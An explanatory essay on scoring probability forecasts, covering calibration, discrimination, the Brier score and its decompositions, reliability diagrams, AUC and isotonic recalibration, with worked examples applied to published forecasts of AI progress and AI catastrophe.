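# Calibration and discrimination in judging AI risk forecasters

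## Calibration, discrimination and the people who forecast AI risk

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, since they issue forecasts daily and soon learn how each one turned out. They judge forecasts on more than one quality, including calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur. They discriminate well if they give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not, as when a forecaster tends to give a 60% chance of rain before wet days and 20% before dry ones. A forecaster can have either quality without the other. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many people now publish probabilities about it, including the probability that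 it kills much of humanity, and their figures differ widely.

### What a score needs

A probability forecast puts a number between 0% and 100% on a definite event with a definite date, such as a 70% chance of rain in Leeds on Saturday. Many predictions are less specific. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a country that "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which nobody can mark right or wrong without a definition of a crisis and a deadline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on expert prediction Harford describes, defines the event and sets a deadline, then waits to see what happens.

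Only settled questions, those with known outcomes, can go into a score. The question about Leeds settles on Saturday night, but questions about AI can be harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had already released them, so the order did not count and the question stayed open.

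The base rate is the share of questions in a set whose answer turned out to be yes. If it rained on 19 of 100 days, the base rate of rain was 19%. Knowing the base rate can make a forecaster look skilled. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists who specialise in the subject, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value.

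The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A meaningful score requires many questions, because one dry day after a 70% forecast is very little evidence about the forecaster's skill.

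### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose 19 of 100 questions resolve yes. Ann forecasts 19% every time. Ben forecasts 10% for each of the 19 events that happen and 0% for each of the 81 that don't. Ann has perfect calibration, since the events she puts at 19% happen 19% of the time, but no discrimination, because nobody could use her forecasts to guess which 19 would happen. Ben discriminates perfectly, but his calibration is terrible because everything he puts at 10% happens.

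Their Brier scores are identical. Ann loses 0.81² on each yes and 0.19² on each no, which averages 0.1539. Ben loses 0.9² on each yes and nothing on each no, which also averages 0.1539. The exact tie depends on the base rate. Ann would score better if the events were more common, and Ben would if they were rarer. But forecasters with different strengths can get similar scores at other base rates too.

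Someone who pays for a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 15% would pay 100 times if she followed Ann's forecasts. If she took Ben's forecasts at face value, she would never pay and would be unprotected in all 19 events. If she had studied Ben's record, she would pay only on the 19 occasions when the event happened.

Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005), in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, describe much the same pair in weather forecasting, as two extreme systems. One always issues the long-run average. The other always predicts departures from the average in the wrong direction, so a user could reverse them and have a perfect forecast. Toth and colleagues conclude that anyone with a long enough record can repair calibration by replacing each forecast with the frequency of events that followed such forecasts, provided that the forecaster and the conditions stay the same. No such correction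 improves discrimination, which takes new knowledge about the thing being forecast. They also warn that users who take an uncorrected forecast at face value can come to serious harm, however much signal it contains.

It is easy to be calibrated without discriminating between events. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, adapts an example from earlier work about a town where it rains on half of all days. One weatherman says 50% every morning. Another says 100% on 50 days out of 100 and 0% on the other 50, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful, because those forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. A good calibration record is still informative when the forecasts vary. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021),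 a calibrated forecaster has no discrimination only if they always state the base rate, so one who says 10% on some occasions and 60% on others must be telling events apart.

Masnadi-Shirazi also argues that two calibrated forecasters who have the same evidence and use all of it should state the same probabilities, so one can forecast better than the other only by having different evidence. That gives some reason to listen to people inside AI companies, who see things that outsiders do not, even if their probabilities seem too high or too low.

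### Other names for the same things

The literature uses several words for these qualities, and not consistently. Meteorologists usually call calibration "reliability". The term is confusing because the Brier score can be split into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, and the part called "reliability" measures error. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that this part shows how far users can take the probabilities at face value, and that lower figures are better.

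Resolution and discrimination are closely related, but they group the data differently. To measure resolution, an analyst groups occasions by forecast, such as all those given 10% and all those given 40%, and checks whether events followed at different rates. To measure discrimination, she groups occasions by outcome and checks whether the forecasts differed. In an example from the Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a system that is just as likely to predict a tornado on days without tornadoes as on days with them has little discrimination. Bröcker (2014), in *Resolution and discrimination*, showed that a forecast has no resolution exactly when it has no discrimination, because both require the forecasts and the outcomes to be statistically dependent. That is reason enough to use one word for both, though two particular measures may still rank a pair of forecasters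 differently.

Sharpness is the tendency to state probabilities near 0% or 100%, and it depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens. Someone who chooses between 0% and 100% by tossing a coin makes forecasts that are as sharp as possible but contain no information. Some writers use "refinement" for the spread of the forecasts, which makes it another word for sharpness, while Masnadi-Shirazi lists both sharpness and resolution among its synonyms. The confusion arises because sharpness and resolution coincide when forecasters are calibrated, since their stated probabilities equal the observed frequencies and so have the same spread. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, points out that the popular advice to make forecasts as sharp as calibration allows depends on forecasters being calibrated. For forecasters in general, he recommends looking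 at resolution, which he interprets as the amount of information in the forecasts.

"Resolution" has a second, unrelated meaning among people who forecast world events. On Metaculus, a website where the public posts probabilities on thousands of questions, a question's resolution is the moment it settles. "Her resolution was good" can therefore be ambiguous in the AI-risk literature, and it is simpler to use "settle" for questions and "discriminate" for forecasters.

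### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Domain experts specialize in the subject, here usually AI or AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both groups and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Much of the systematic evidence comes from surveys like this.

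Company leaders and prominent researchers mostly give their figures in interviews, often under the label p(doom), short for the probability of doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, offered 10% to 20% while saying that anybody who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess". In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten.

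Public figures may state probabilities for reasons other than accuracy, such as the attention and reputation that Harford lists. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who advertised the forecasts that came true. Guarding against such selective reporting requires a complete list of a person's forecasts, which interviews do not supply.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus keep complete lists. In a discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, one reader reported a Brier score of 0.126 for the site's combined forecasts, counting each question over its whole life up to March 2023. That is far better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. But if 15% of the questions had turned out yes, always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.1275, so the site's score means little without the base rate.

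AI systems have recently begun to forecast AI risk too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, that asks four leading models the same risk questions and publishes the median answer. In September 2026, the models' probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Three kinds of question

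Some AI questions concern progress, such as when a system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or when a chatbot's novel will become a bestseller. Many of these can be settled within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a question with a much longer wait, which is when more than half of the institute's panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) exists. Most experts expected that before 2100, and their median forecast was 2050.

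Other forecasts concern intermediate harms and warning signs. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The survey also covered cybercrime losses, which the FBI counts every year. They came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and for 2026 the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters have little track record on these questions so far, but it will grow.

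Forecasters cannot build a track record on catastrophes, which the institute defines as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Harford remarks that setting a deadline and waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He sees some promise in smaller losses, which people can observe and which might provide information about larger ones. It is unclear how much, since someone could be good at forecasting software benchmarks but poor at judging whether AI will kill anybody.

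So only questions about AI progress have a sizeable record of resolved forecasts, and they are also the questions on which the forecasters disagree least. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk agreed much more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. When two people give nearly the same forecasts, the outcomes are little help in judging which of them is the better forecaster.

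### How far apart the forecasters are

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (median) | AI-caused catastrophe, over 10% of people dead | 2050 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models (median) | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people dead | 2050 | 6% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | None reported | About 20% | Scribner |
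| Dario Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | None reported | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None reported | 99.99% | Scribner |

Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Accounts of the same person's estimate can also differ. Scribner reports 25% as Amodei's upper figure for a catastrophic outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner reproduces, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Different definitions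 of catastrophe probably explain much of this seventyfold gap.

Forecasters still disagree widely when the question is carefully worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that asked 22 people who disagreed about AI whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the probability at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

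Disagreement about the speed of AI progress doesn't explain much of the gap between the worried and the sceptical participants either. The institute's panel answered the catastrophe question twice, once assuming slow progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress, and the median expert's probability for 2100 rose from 2% to 10%. That fivefold change is large, but it would leave most of the gap in place.

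A reader choosing between such people might look up their Brier scores on the progress questions and follow whoever did best. Ann and Ben show why this can go wrong. The worried forecasters may state numbers that are too high but put their highest numbers on the right events, in which case it makes sense to lower the numbers and keep listening to them. Or they may simply state high numbers about everything. The 2022 tournament offers weak evidence of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. The evidence is weak because a person who had correctly concluded that the century is dangerous would do the same.

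## Splitting a forecaster's score into its parts

If a forecaster has a record of settled questions, an analyst can tell whether the high numbers went to the right events or to everything alike. The tool for this is Murphy's 1973 formula, which splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration raises a Brier score and discrimination lowers it, and lower scores are better. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same set.

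### Murphy's formula

Written out in full, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The split applies to a forecaster who has answered N questions using a limited set of probabilities, such as 10%, 30% and 90%. Questions that received the same probability form a group, numbered k. In group k, pₖ is the probability the forecaster stated, nₖ is the number of questions and fₖ is the fraction of them that turned out yes. The base rate across all N questions is b, and Σ means the sum over the groups.

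The miscalibration term averages the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, giving larger groups more weight. It is zero if events in every group happened exactly as often as the forecaster said. The discrimination term, which Murphy called resolution, averages the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate. It is zero if events were equally common in every group, however different the forecaster's stated probabilities were. The stated probability pₖ does not appear in the discrimination term.

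The uncertainty term is 0.25 if half of the events happen, 0.16 if a fifth do and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does. So, as JWGFVR warns, a forecaster with no skill can more easily get a good Brier score when the event is rare.

The formula follows from algebra. In a group where the forecaster said p and a fraction f of the events happened, the average squared gap is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The (p − f)² part is zero if the forecaster states the right frequency, and its average over the groups is the miscalibration term. The f(1 − f) part doesn't depend on the number the forecaster states. Its average over the groups is b(1 − b) minus the discrimination term, because the total variance of the outcomes is the variance within groups plus the variance between them.

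The formula explains why Ann, who always says 19%, ties with Ben, who says 10% before events and 0% otherwise. Uncertainty is 0.1539 for both. Ann's miscalibration and discrimination are both zero. Ben's are both 0.1539, so they cancel out.

### Two forecasters, worked in full

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, answer the same 100 questions, and 20 of the events happen. The base rate is 20%, so uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. Each forecaster uses only two probabilities. The analyst first groups each forecaster's questions by the probability given and counts the events in each group.

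| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| A | 30% | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

A's miscalibration is 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.45)² + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.033)², which comes to 0.081 + 0.043 = 0.124. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of questions in each group. A's discrimination is 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.20)² + 0.6 × (0.033 − 0.20)², which comes to 0.025 + 0.017 = 0.042. The Brier score is therefore 0.124 − 0.042 + 0.160 = 0.242.

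B's stated probabilities match the frequencies exactly, so miscalibration is 0. Discrimination is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20)² + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.20)² = 0.010, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.010 + 0.160 = 0.150.

Anyone who always said 20% would have scored 0.160. By the Brier score alone, B is slightly better than that and A is far worse. A's forecasts are also much too high, averaging 54% when only 20% of the forecast events happened. But 18 of the 20 events that happened were among the 40 questions to which A gave 90%, while only 15 were among the 50 questions to which B gave the higher number. A's discrimination term is about four times B's, which shows that a forecaster can be badly calibrated and still discriminate well.

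The opposite of A is a forecaster who picks numbers at random. Events happen at roughly the base rate in every group of forecasts, so there is almost no discrimination, and the stated numbers are far from the observed frequencies. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events on prediction markets, includes a random forecaster for comparison. It reports that the random forecaster has a very large miscalibration term and near-zero discrimination, while the agents built on language models have little miscalibration and substantial discrimination.

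### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that an analyst can get the same three terms by scoring three sets of forecasts. The raw set contains the forecasts as issued. The recalibrated set replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group. The base-rate set gives every question the base rate.

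- Miscalibration is the raw score minus the recalibrated score.
- Discrimination is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score.
- Uncertainty is the base-rate score.

To recalibrate A, the analyst replaces 90% with 45% and 30% with 3.3%, which lowers A's Brier score from 0.242 to 0.118. The difference, 0.124, is A's miscalibration, the part of the score that comes from stating the wrong numbers. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.160, so A's discrimination is 0.160 − 0.118 = 0.042. B is already calibrated and stays at 0.150, which is worse than A's recalibrated score.

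| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.124 | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.118 |
| B | 0 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The score of 0.118 was calculated in hindsight, using frequencies from the same 100 questions, so A would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

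The same reversal happens with real forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared daily forecasts of solar flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, at 0.184 against 0.193. The Dublin forecasts had more discrimination (0.052 against 0.035) but were much worse calibrated (miscalibration of 0.034 against 0.007), mostly because their probabilities were too high. If both sets had been recalibrated in hindsight, the Dublin forecasts would have scored about 0.16 and the Korean forecasts about 0.18. To compare many forecasters at once, Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest a chart with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other. Forecasters with the same overall score lie on the same sloping line.

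Siegert's version also lets the analyst replace the base rate with a tougher standard of comparison. He recommends the forecast people would use if they did not have the one under test. European summers warmed over the 27 years he studied, so the previous summer's temperature was a better forecast than the long-run average. Switching to it lowered the discrimination term for the temperature forecasts he was scoring from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. Many questions about AI progress also have a trend. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a benchmark score will keep rising deserves little credit if extending the trend line would have given the same answer.

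### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the calculation as a graph. The analyst plots one point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. She adds a diagonal line, where the two are equal, and a horizontal line at the base rate. Printing the number of questions beside each point also helps, since a point based on three questions is weak evidence.

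B's points, at 10% and 30%, lie exactly on the diagonal. A's lie far below it, one at 90% across and 45% up, the other at 30% across and 3.3% up. A point below the diagonal means the probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low.

The diagram shows both sums in Murphy's formula. Squaring the points' vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting them by group size and adding them up gives the miscalibration term. Doing the same with their distances from the horizontal line gives the discrimination term. A group therefore improves on the base-rate forecast only if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. A's 90% group is 45 percentage points from the diagonal and 25 from the horizontal line, and the 30% group is 27 from the diagonal and 17 from the horizontal line, so both groups make the score worse.

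A discriminates better than B because A's observed frequencies differ more, even though A's curve is flatter. A's curve rises by 42 points of frequency over 60 points of probability, while B's rises by 20 over 20. JWGFVR advises that a flatter curve means less resolution, which is safe for forecasters who use a similar range of probabilities but fails for A and B.

Weather models often show a milder problem than A's. Their curve is commonly shallower than the diagonal but crosses it near the base rate, according to *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Such forecasts are overconfident, with high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are too low. The guide tells users to adjust the probabilities even when the curve is close to the diagonal.

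### Why new labels cannot add discrimination

Recalibration changes the probability given to each group of questions, but not which questions are in the group. The discrimination term depends only on the group sizes, how often the events in each group happened, and the base rate, so it stays the same. Someone who recalibrates A has only A's stated probabilities to work with, so all 40 questions that A put at 90% must get the same new number, even though 18 of the events happened and 22 didn't.

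In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) state the general result that no relabeling of a forecast has a better expected score than replacing each number with the true frequency of the event when that number is forecast.

However, relabelling can eliminate discrimination if it merges groups. If an analyst replaced both of B's numbers with 20%, the forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated, but discrimination would fall to zero and the score would worsen from 0.150 to 0.160.

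Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a damaging case of this in machine learning. Earlier researchers had recommended a way of recalibrating image classifiers, which are programs that assign probabilities to the possible contents of a picture. The method divides the range from 0% to 100% into fixed bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. Resin tested it on seven classifiers and a standard ten-category set of pictures. The average miscalibration term fell from 0.0006 to 0.0001, but discrimination also fell, from 0.083 to 0.072. The Brier score worsened from 0.008 to 0.018, and the share of pictures labelled wrongly rose from 4.9% to 11%. Someone who checked only calibration would have seen only an improvement. Other recalibration methods left discrimination almost unchanged.

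### Measuring discrimination by rank

Another measure of discrimination depends only on how the forecaster ranked the questions by probability. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for someone who always ranks events that happened above those that didn't, and 0.5 for someone who cannot tell them apart.

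The example has 20 events and 80 non-events, which makes 1,600 pairs. A gave 90% to 18 events and 30% to 58 non-events, so A ranked the event higher in 18 × 58 = 1,044 pairs. A gave both questions the same probability in another 512 pairs, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 256. A's AUC is 1,300 / 1,600 = 0.81. B ranked the event higher in 675 pairs and tied the two questions in 750, which gives an AUC of 0.66.

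The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every forecast level that could trigger an alarm. Someone who raises an alarm whenever A says 90% catches 18 of the 20 events, a hit rate of 90%, and raises false alarms on 22 of the 80 non-events, a false alarm rate of 27.5%. Raising an alarm whenever B says 30% gives a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 44%. Better forecasters have curves closer to the top left corner.

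Recalibrating A leaves the AUC at 0.81 because the forecasts stay in the same order when 90% becomes 45% and 30% becomes 3.3%. JWGFVR therefore calls the ROC a measure of "potential usefulness". The AUC also has an advantage when forecasters have answered different sets of questions. Unlike the Brier score, it does not change with the base rate, provided that the distributions of the forecaster's numbers for events and for non-events each stay the same (Prati and Johari 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*).

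Choosing a forecaster by AUC alone would be a mistake, though. Someone who gave 99% to every event that happened and 98% to every event that didn't would have a perfect AUC of 1, but anyone who believed those forecasts would think every event was almost certain. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an example in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected AUC than the true ones. They prefer the discrimination term of the Brier score, which also stays the same when the probabilities are replaced by others in the same order, and is on the same scale as that score.

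### Choosing the groups

A and B each used only two numbers, so their forecasts were already grouped. Real forecasters may say 4%, 7%, 12% and 35% and rarely repeat a number. If every question formed its own group, the frequency in each group would be either 0% or 100%. The recalibrated forecasts would then match the outcomes exactly, and the forecaster would appear to discriminate perfectly, whatever she had said.

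The usual remedy is to put nearby forecasts in the same bin, such as everything from 10% to 20%, but the results then depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) show this in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, using forecasts of rain on 92 days in Niamey, Niger. They drew the reliability diagram for one forecasting method with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically.

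Binning has a smaller drawback as well, which is that the terms may not add up exactly to the original score. If one bin contains both 11% and 19%, Murphy's formula needs a single number for the bin, and analysts usually take the average. Siegert explains that the mismatch arises because this slightly changes the forecasts being analysed. Taking differences between scores avoids the mismatch, but the method of recalibration still affects the results, so the third decimal place means little when the record is short. Siegert decomposed 27 forecasts of whether a summer would be hotter than the one before. With five bins, miscalibration was 0.022 and discrimination 0.125. When he fitted a smooth curve instead, miscalibration was 0.010 and discrimination 0.113.

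Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's method, called CORP, lets the data choose the groups. It assumes only that events do not become rarer as the stated probability rises. The technique is known as isotonic regression, and a simple procedure carries it out:

1. Sort the questions by stated probability, and start with each question as its own group.
2. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the group after it, merge the two and use their combined frequency.
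3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

Here it is with six questions:

| Stated probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two mergers | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The event at 10% happened and the one at 20% did not, so the procedure merges those two questions and gives them a frequency of a half. That is still higher than the zero at 40%, so it adds the 40% question and the frequency falls to a third. The frequencies now rise with the forecasts, so the procedure stops. The raw forecasts score 0.202, the recalibrated forecasts score 0.111, and always forecasting the base rate of a half scores 0.250. Siegert's differences therefore give a miscalibration of 0.091 (0.202 − 0.111) and a discrimination of 0.139 (0.250 − 0.111).

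CORP doesn't require the analyst to choose bins, so two analysts with the same record will get the same answer. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the terms are never negative and that they add up exactly. They also proved that, among groupings in which the frequencies never fall as the forecast rises, no other produces recalibrated forecasts that score better. When the frequencies already rise with the forecast, as they do for A and B, they proved that CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's formula.

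Under CORP, the European Centre's system in Niamey looked much like forecaster A. The system, which Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as world-leading, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate. Its miscalibration was 0.066 and its discrimination 0.044. A simple reference forecast scored 0.234 but had a discrimination of only 0.032. Recalibrating the European system in hindsight would have improved its score to 0.200, well ahead of the reference forecast.

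The assumption that frequencies rise with the forecast can be wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of recalibration methods, notes that isotonic regression gives worse results when they do not. The extreme case is a system, described by Toth and colleagues, that always points the wrong way. Murphy's discrimination term for this system is as large as possible, because the term squares the gaps and so ignores their direction, while CORP merges all the questions into one group and finds no discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that forecasters usually dismiss falling frequencies as flukes. That seems right for a short record, but a long record that consistently points the wrong way is unlikely to be a fluke. An AUC well below 0.5 is a sign that the forecasts point the wrong way.

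### What one number leaves out

Even a perfectly recalibrated forecast may not use everything the forecaster knows. Suppose that 20 of the 40 questions to which A gave 90% were about cyberattacks, and 16 of those happened. The other 20 were about new laws, and 2 of those happened. Recalibrated A gives 45% to all 40. Someone who also looked at the topic could give 80% to the cyberattacks and 10% to the laws, which would improve the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.069 and raise discrimination from 0.042 to 0.091. A reliability diagram would not show this room for improvement, because recalibrated A's points already lie on the diagonal.

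Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give this loss its own term. They split the expected Brier score into three parts that add together:

- miscalibration, the average of (S − C)², where S is the stated probability and C is the frequency of events that follow such a statement
- information loss, the average of (C − Q)², where Q is the probability that someone could work out from everything the forecaster had to go on
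- remaining uncertainty, the average of Q(1 − Q), which nobody with that evidence could avoid

In one example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of a yes and the other half have a 10% chance. The forecaster has the evidence to tell the two groups apart but forecasts 50% for every case. Miscalibration is zero, but the expected score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is information loss and 0.09 is unavoidable.

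Recalibration reduces only the miscalibration part. In a simulation, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that it brought miscalibration close to zero but left information loss essentially unchanged. They also found that a model that used more of the evidence had much less information loss. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, notes that recalibration can increase the loss if it merges different scores into one.

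Information loss is hard to measure in human forecasters because the analyst needs an estimate of Q, which the forecaster's probabilities alone cannot supply. But the analyst can recover some of the missing information. If the record is long enough, the analyst can decompose it by topic, so that a forecaster who is good on cyberattacks and poor on legislation is judged separately on each. A forecaster's written reasons may also distinguish cases to which she gave the same number.

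Combining several people's forecasts into one number causes a related problem, and surveys of AI risk usually report a panel's median. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado imagine two forecasters who each say either 25% or 75%, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both say 25%, always happens when both say 75% and happens half of the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. Their average scores better, at 0.156, but is no longer calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens when it is 75%. Each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks, so when they agree, the combined forecast should be more extreme than either one alone. In this example recalibration fully corrects the problem and lowers the score to 0.125, but it requires a record of the averages,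 because each forecaster's own record is already calibrated.

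## Checking that the parts measure skill

Murphy's formula splits any set of probabilities and outcomes into three terms, even if the forecaster chose the probabilities at random. Knowledge of the subject can produce a large discrimination term, but so can a mixture of easy and hard questions, a short record, or a single trend that settled many questions. An analyst can test for these other causes, but the tests and corrections work best on records much longer than most AI forecasters have.

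### What the record must contain

The formula needs a stated probability for every question, and many public track records don't include these. The Prediction Archive, for example, is a database that uses AI to collect predictions made over many decades and check whether they came true. The economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Prediction Archive* that he is the database's highest-ranked individual. The ranks depend on the Wilson score, which is usually the lower end of a confidence interval for a success rate. Nine correct predictions out of ten give a Wilson score of 60%, while 80 out of 100 give 71%, so the longer record ranks higher despite its lower hit rate. This is why Tabarrok outranks Bryan Caplan, who was more accurate but made fewer predictions. Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes seems to count remarks about current events as predictions.

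The Wilson score is a sensible way to compare hit rates, but a hit rate can't be split into calibration and discrimination. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* lists 14,035 forecasts from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Of the 5,807 graded so far, 41% came true cleanly. Whether that is a good rate depends on how likely the predicted events were. Suppose an analyst treats every graded prediction as a 100% forecast and counts any that didn't come true cleanly as a miss. All the predictions then fall into one group, whose frequency is also the base rate, so discrimination is zero. Miscalibration is 0.59² = 0.348, uncertainty is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242, and they add up to 0.59, the share of misses. The same method would give zero discrimination for every forecaster in the ledger, however knowledgeable.

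The analyst also cannot fill in the missing probabilities afterwards. If she translated "probably" into 70% and "almost certainly" into 95%, some of the miscalibration she measured would come from her translations rather than from the forecaster.

The wording of the questions also affects the terms. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% on 50 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, and 20% on another 50, of which 10 resolve yes. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a discrimination of 0.090, an uncertainty of 0.250 and a Brier score of 0.160. If the organisers had phrased the second 50 questions in the negative, asking, for example, whether a bill would fail instead of whether it would pass, the forecaster would have given 80% on those too, and 40 would have resolved yes. All 100 questions would then be in one group with a frequency of 80%. The Brier score would still be 0.160, but discrimination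 would drop to zero and uncertainty to 0.160.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, ran into this problem with a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Its questions ranged from elections to the spread of disease, and some had several possible answers listed in an arbitrary order. A base rate for "the first answer listed" is meaningless across such questions, and the terms of the decomposition change with the order. Merkle and Hartman therefore compute the terms under many possible orderings and average them. For yes-or-no questions about AI, it may be enough to follow a fixed convention, such as always using "yes" to mean a change from the present situation, and to score everyone on the same wording.

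Forecasters also need to have answered the same questions at the same times. Otherwise their uncertainty terms differ, and someone who answered a week before a question settled has seen evidence that wasn't available a year earlier. Merkle and Hartman's method requires a complete set of answers from everyone, and they suggest that analysts with gaps estimate the missing forecasts or use a statistical model. A simpler remedy is to compare only the questions and dates that the forecasters share. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* does this for superforecasters and the prediction market Polymarket on central bank decisions. It uses only the meetings and days for which both had forecasts, so it leaves out one meeting in spring 2024 that Polymarket didn't cover. Superforecasters were more accurate. Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so has an interest in that result,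 but its way of matching the two records is sound.

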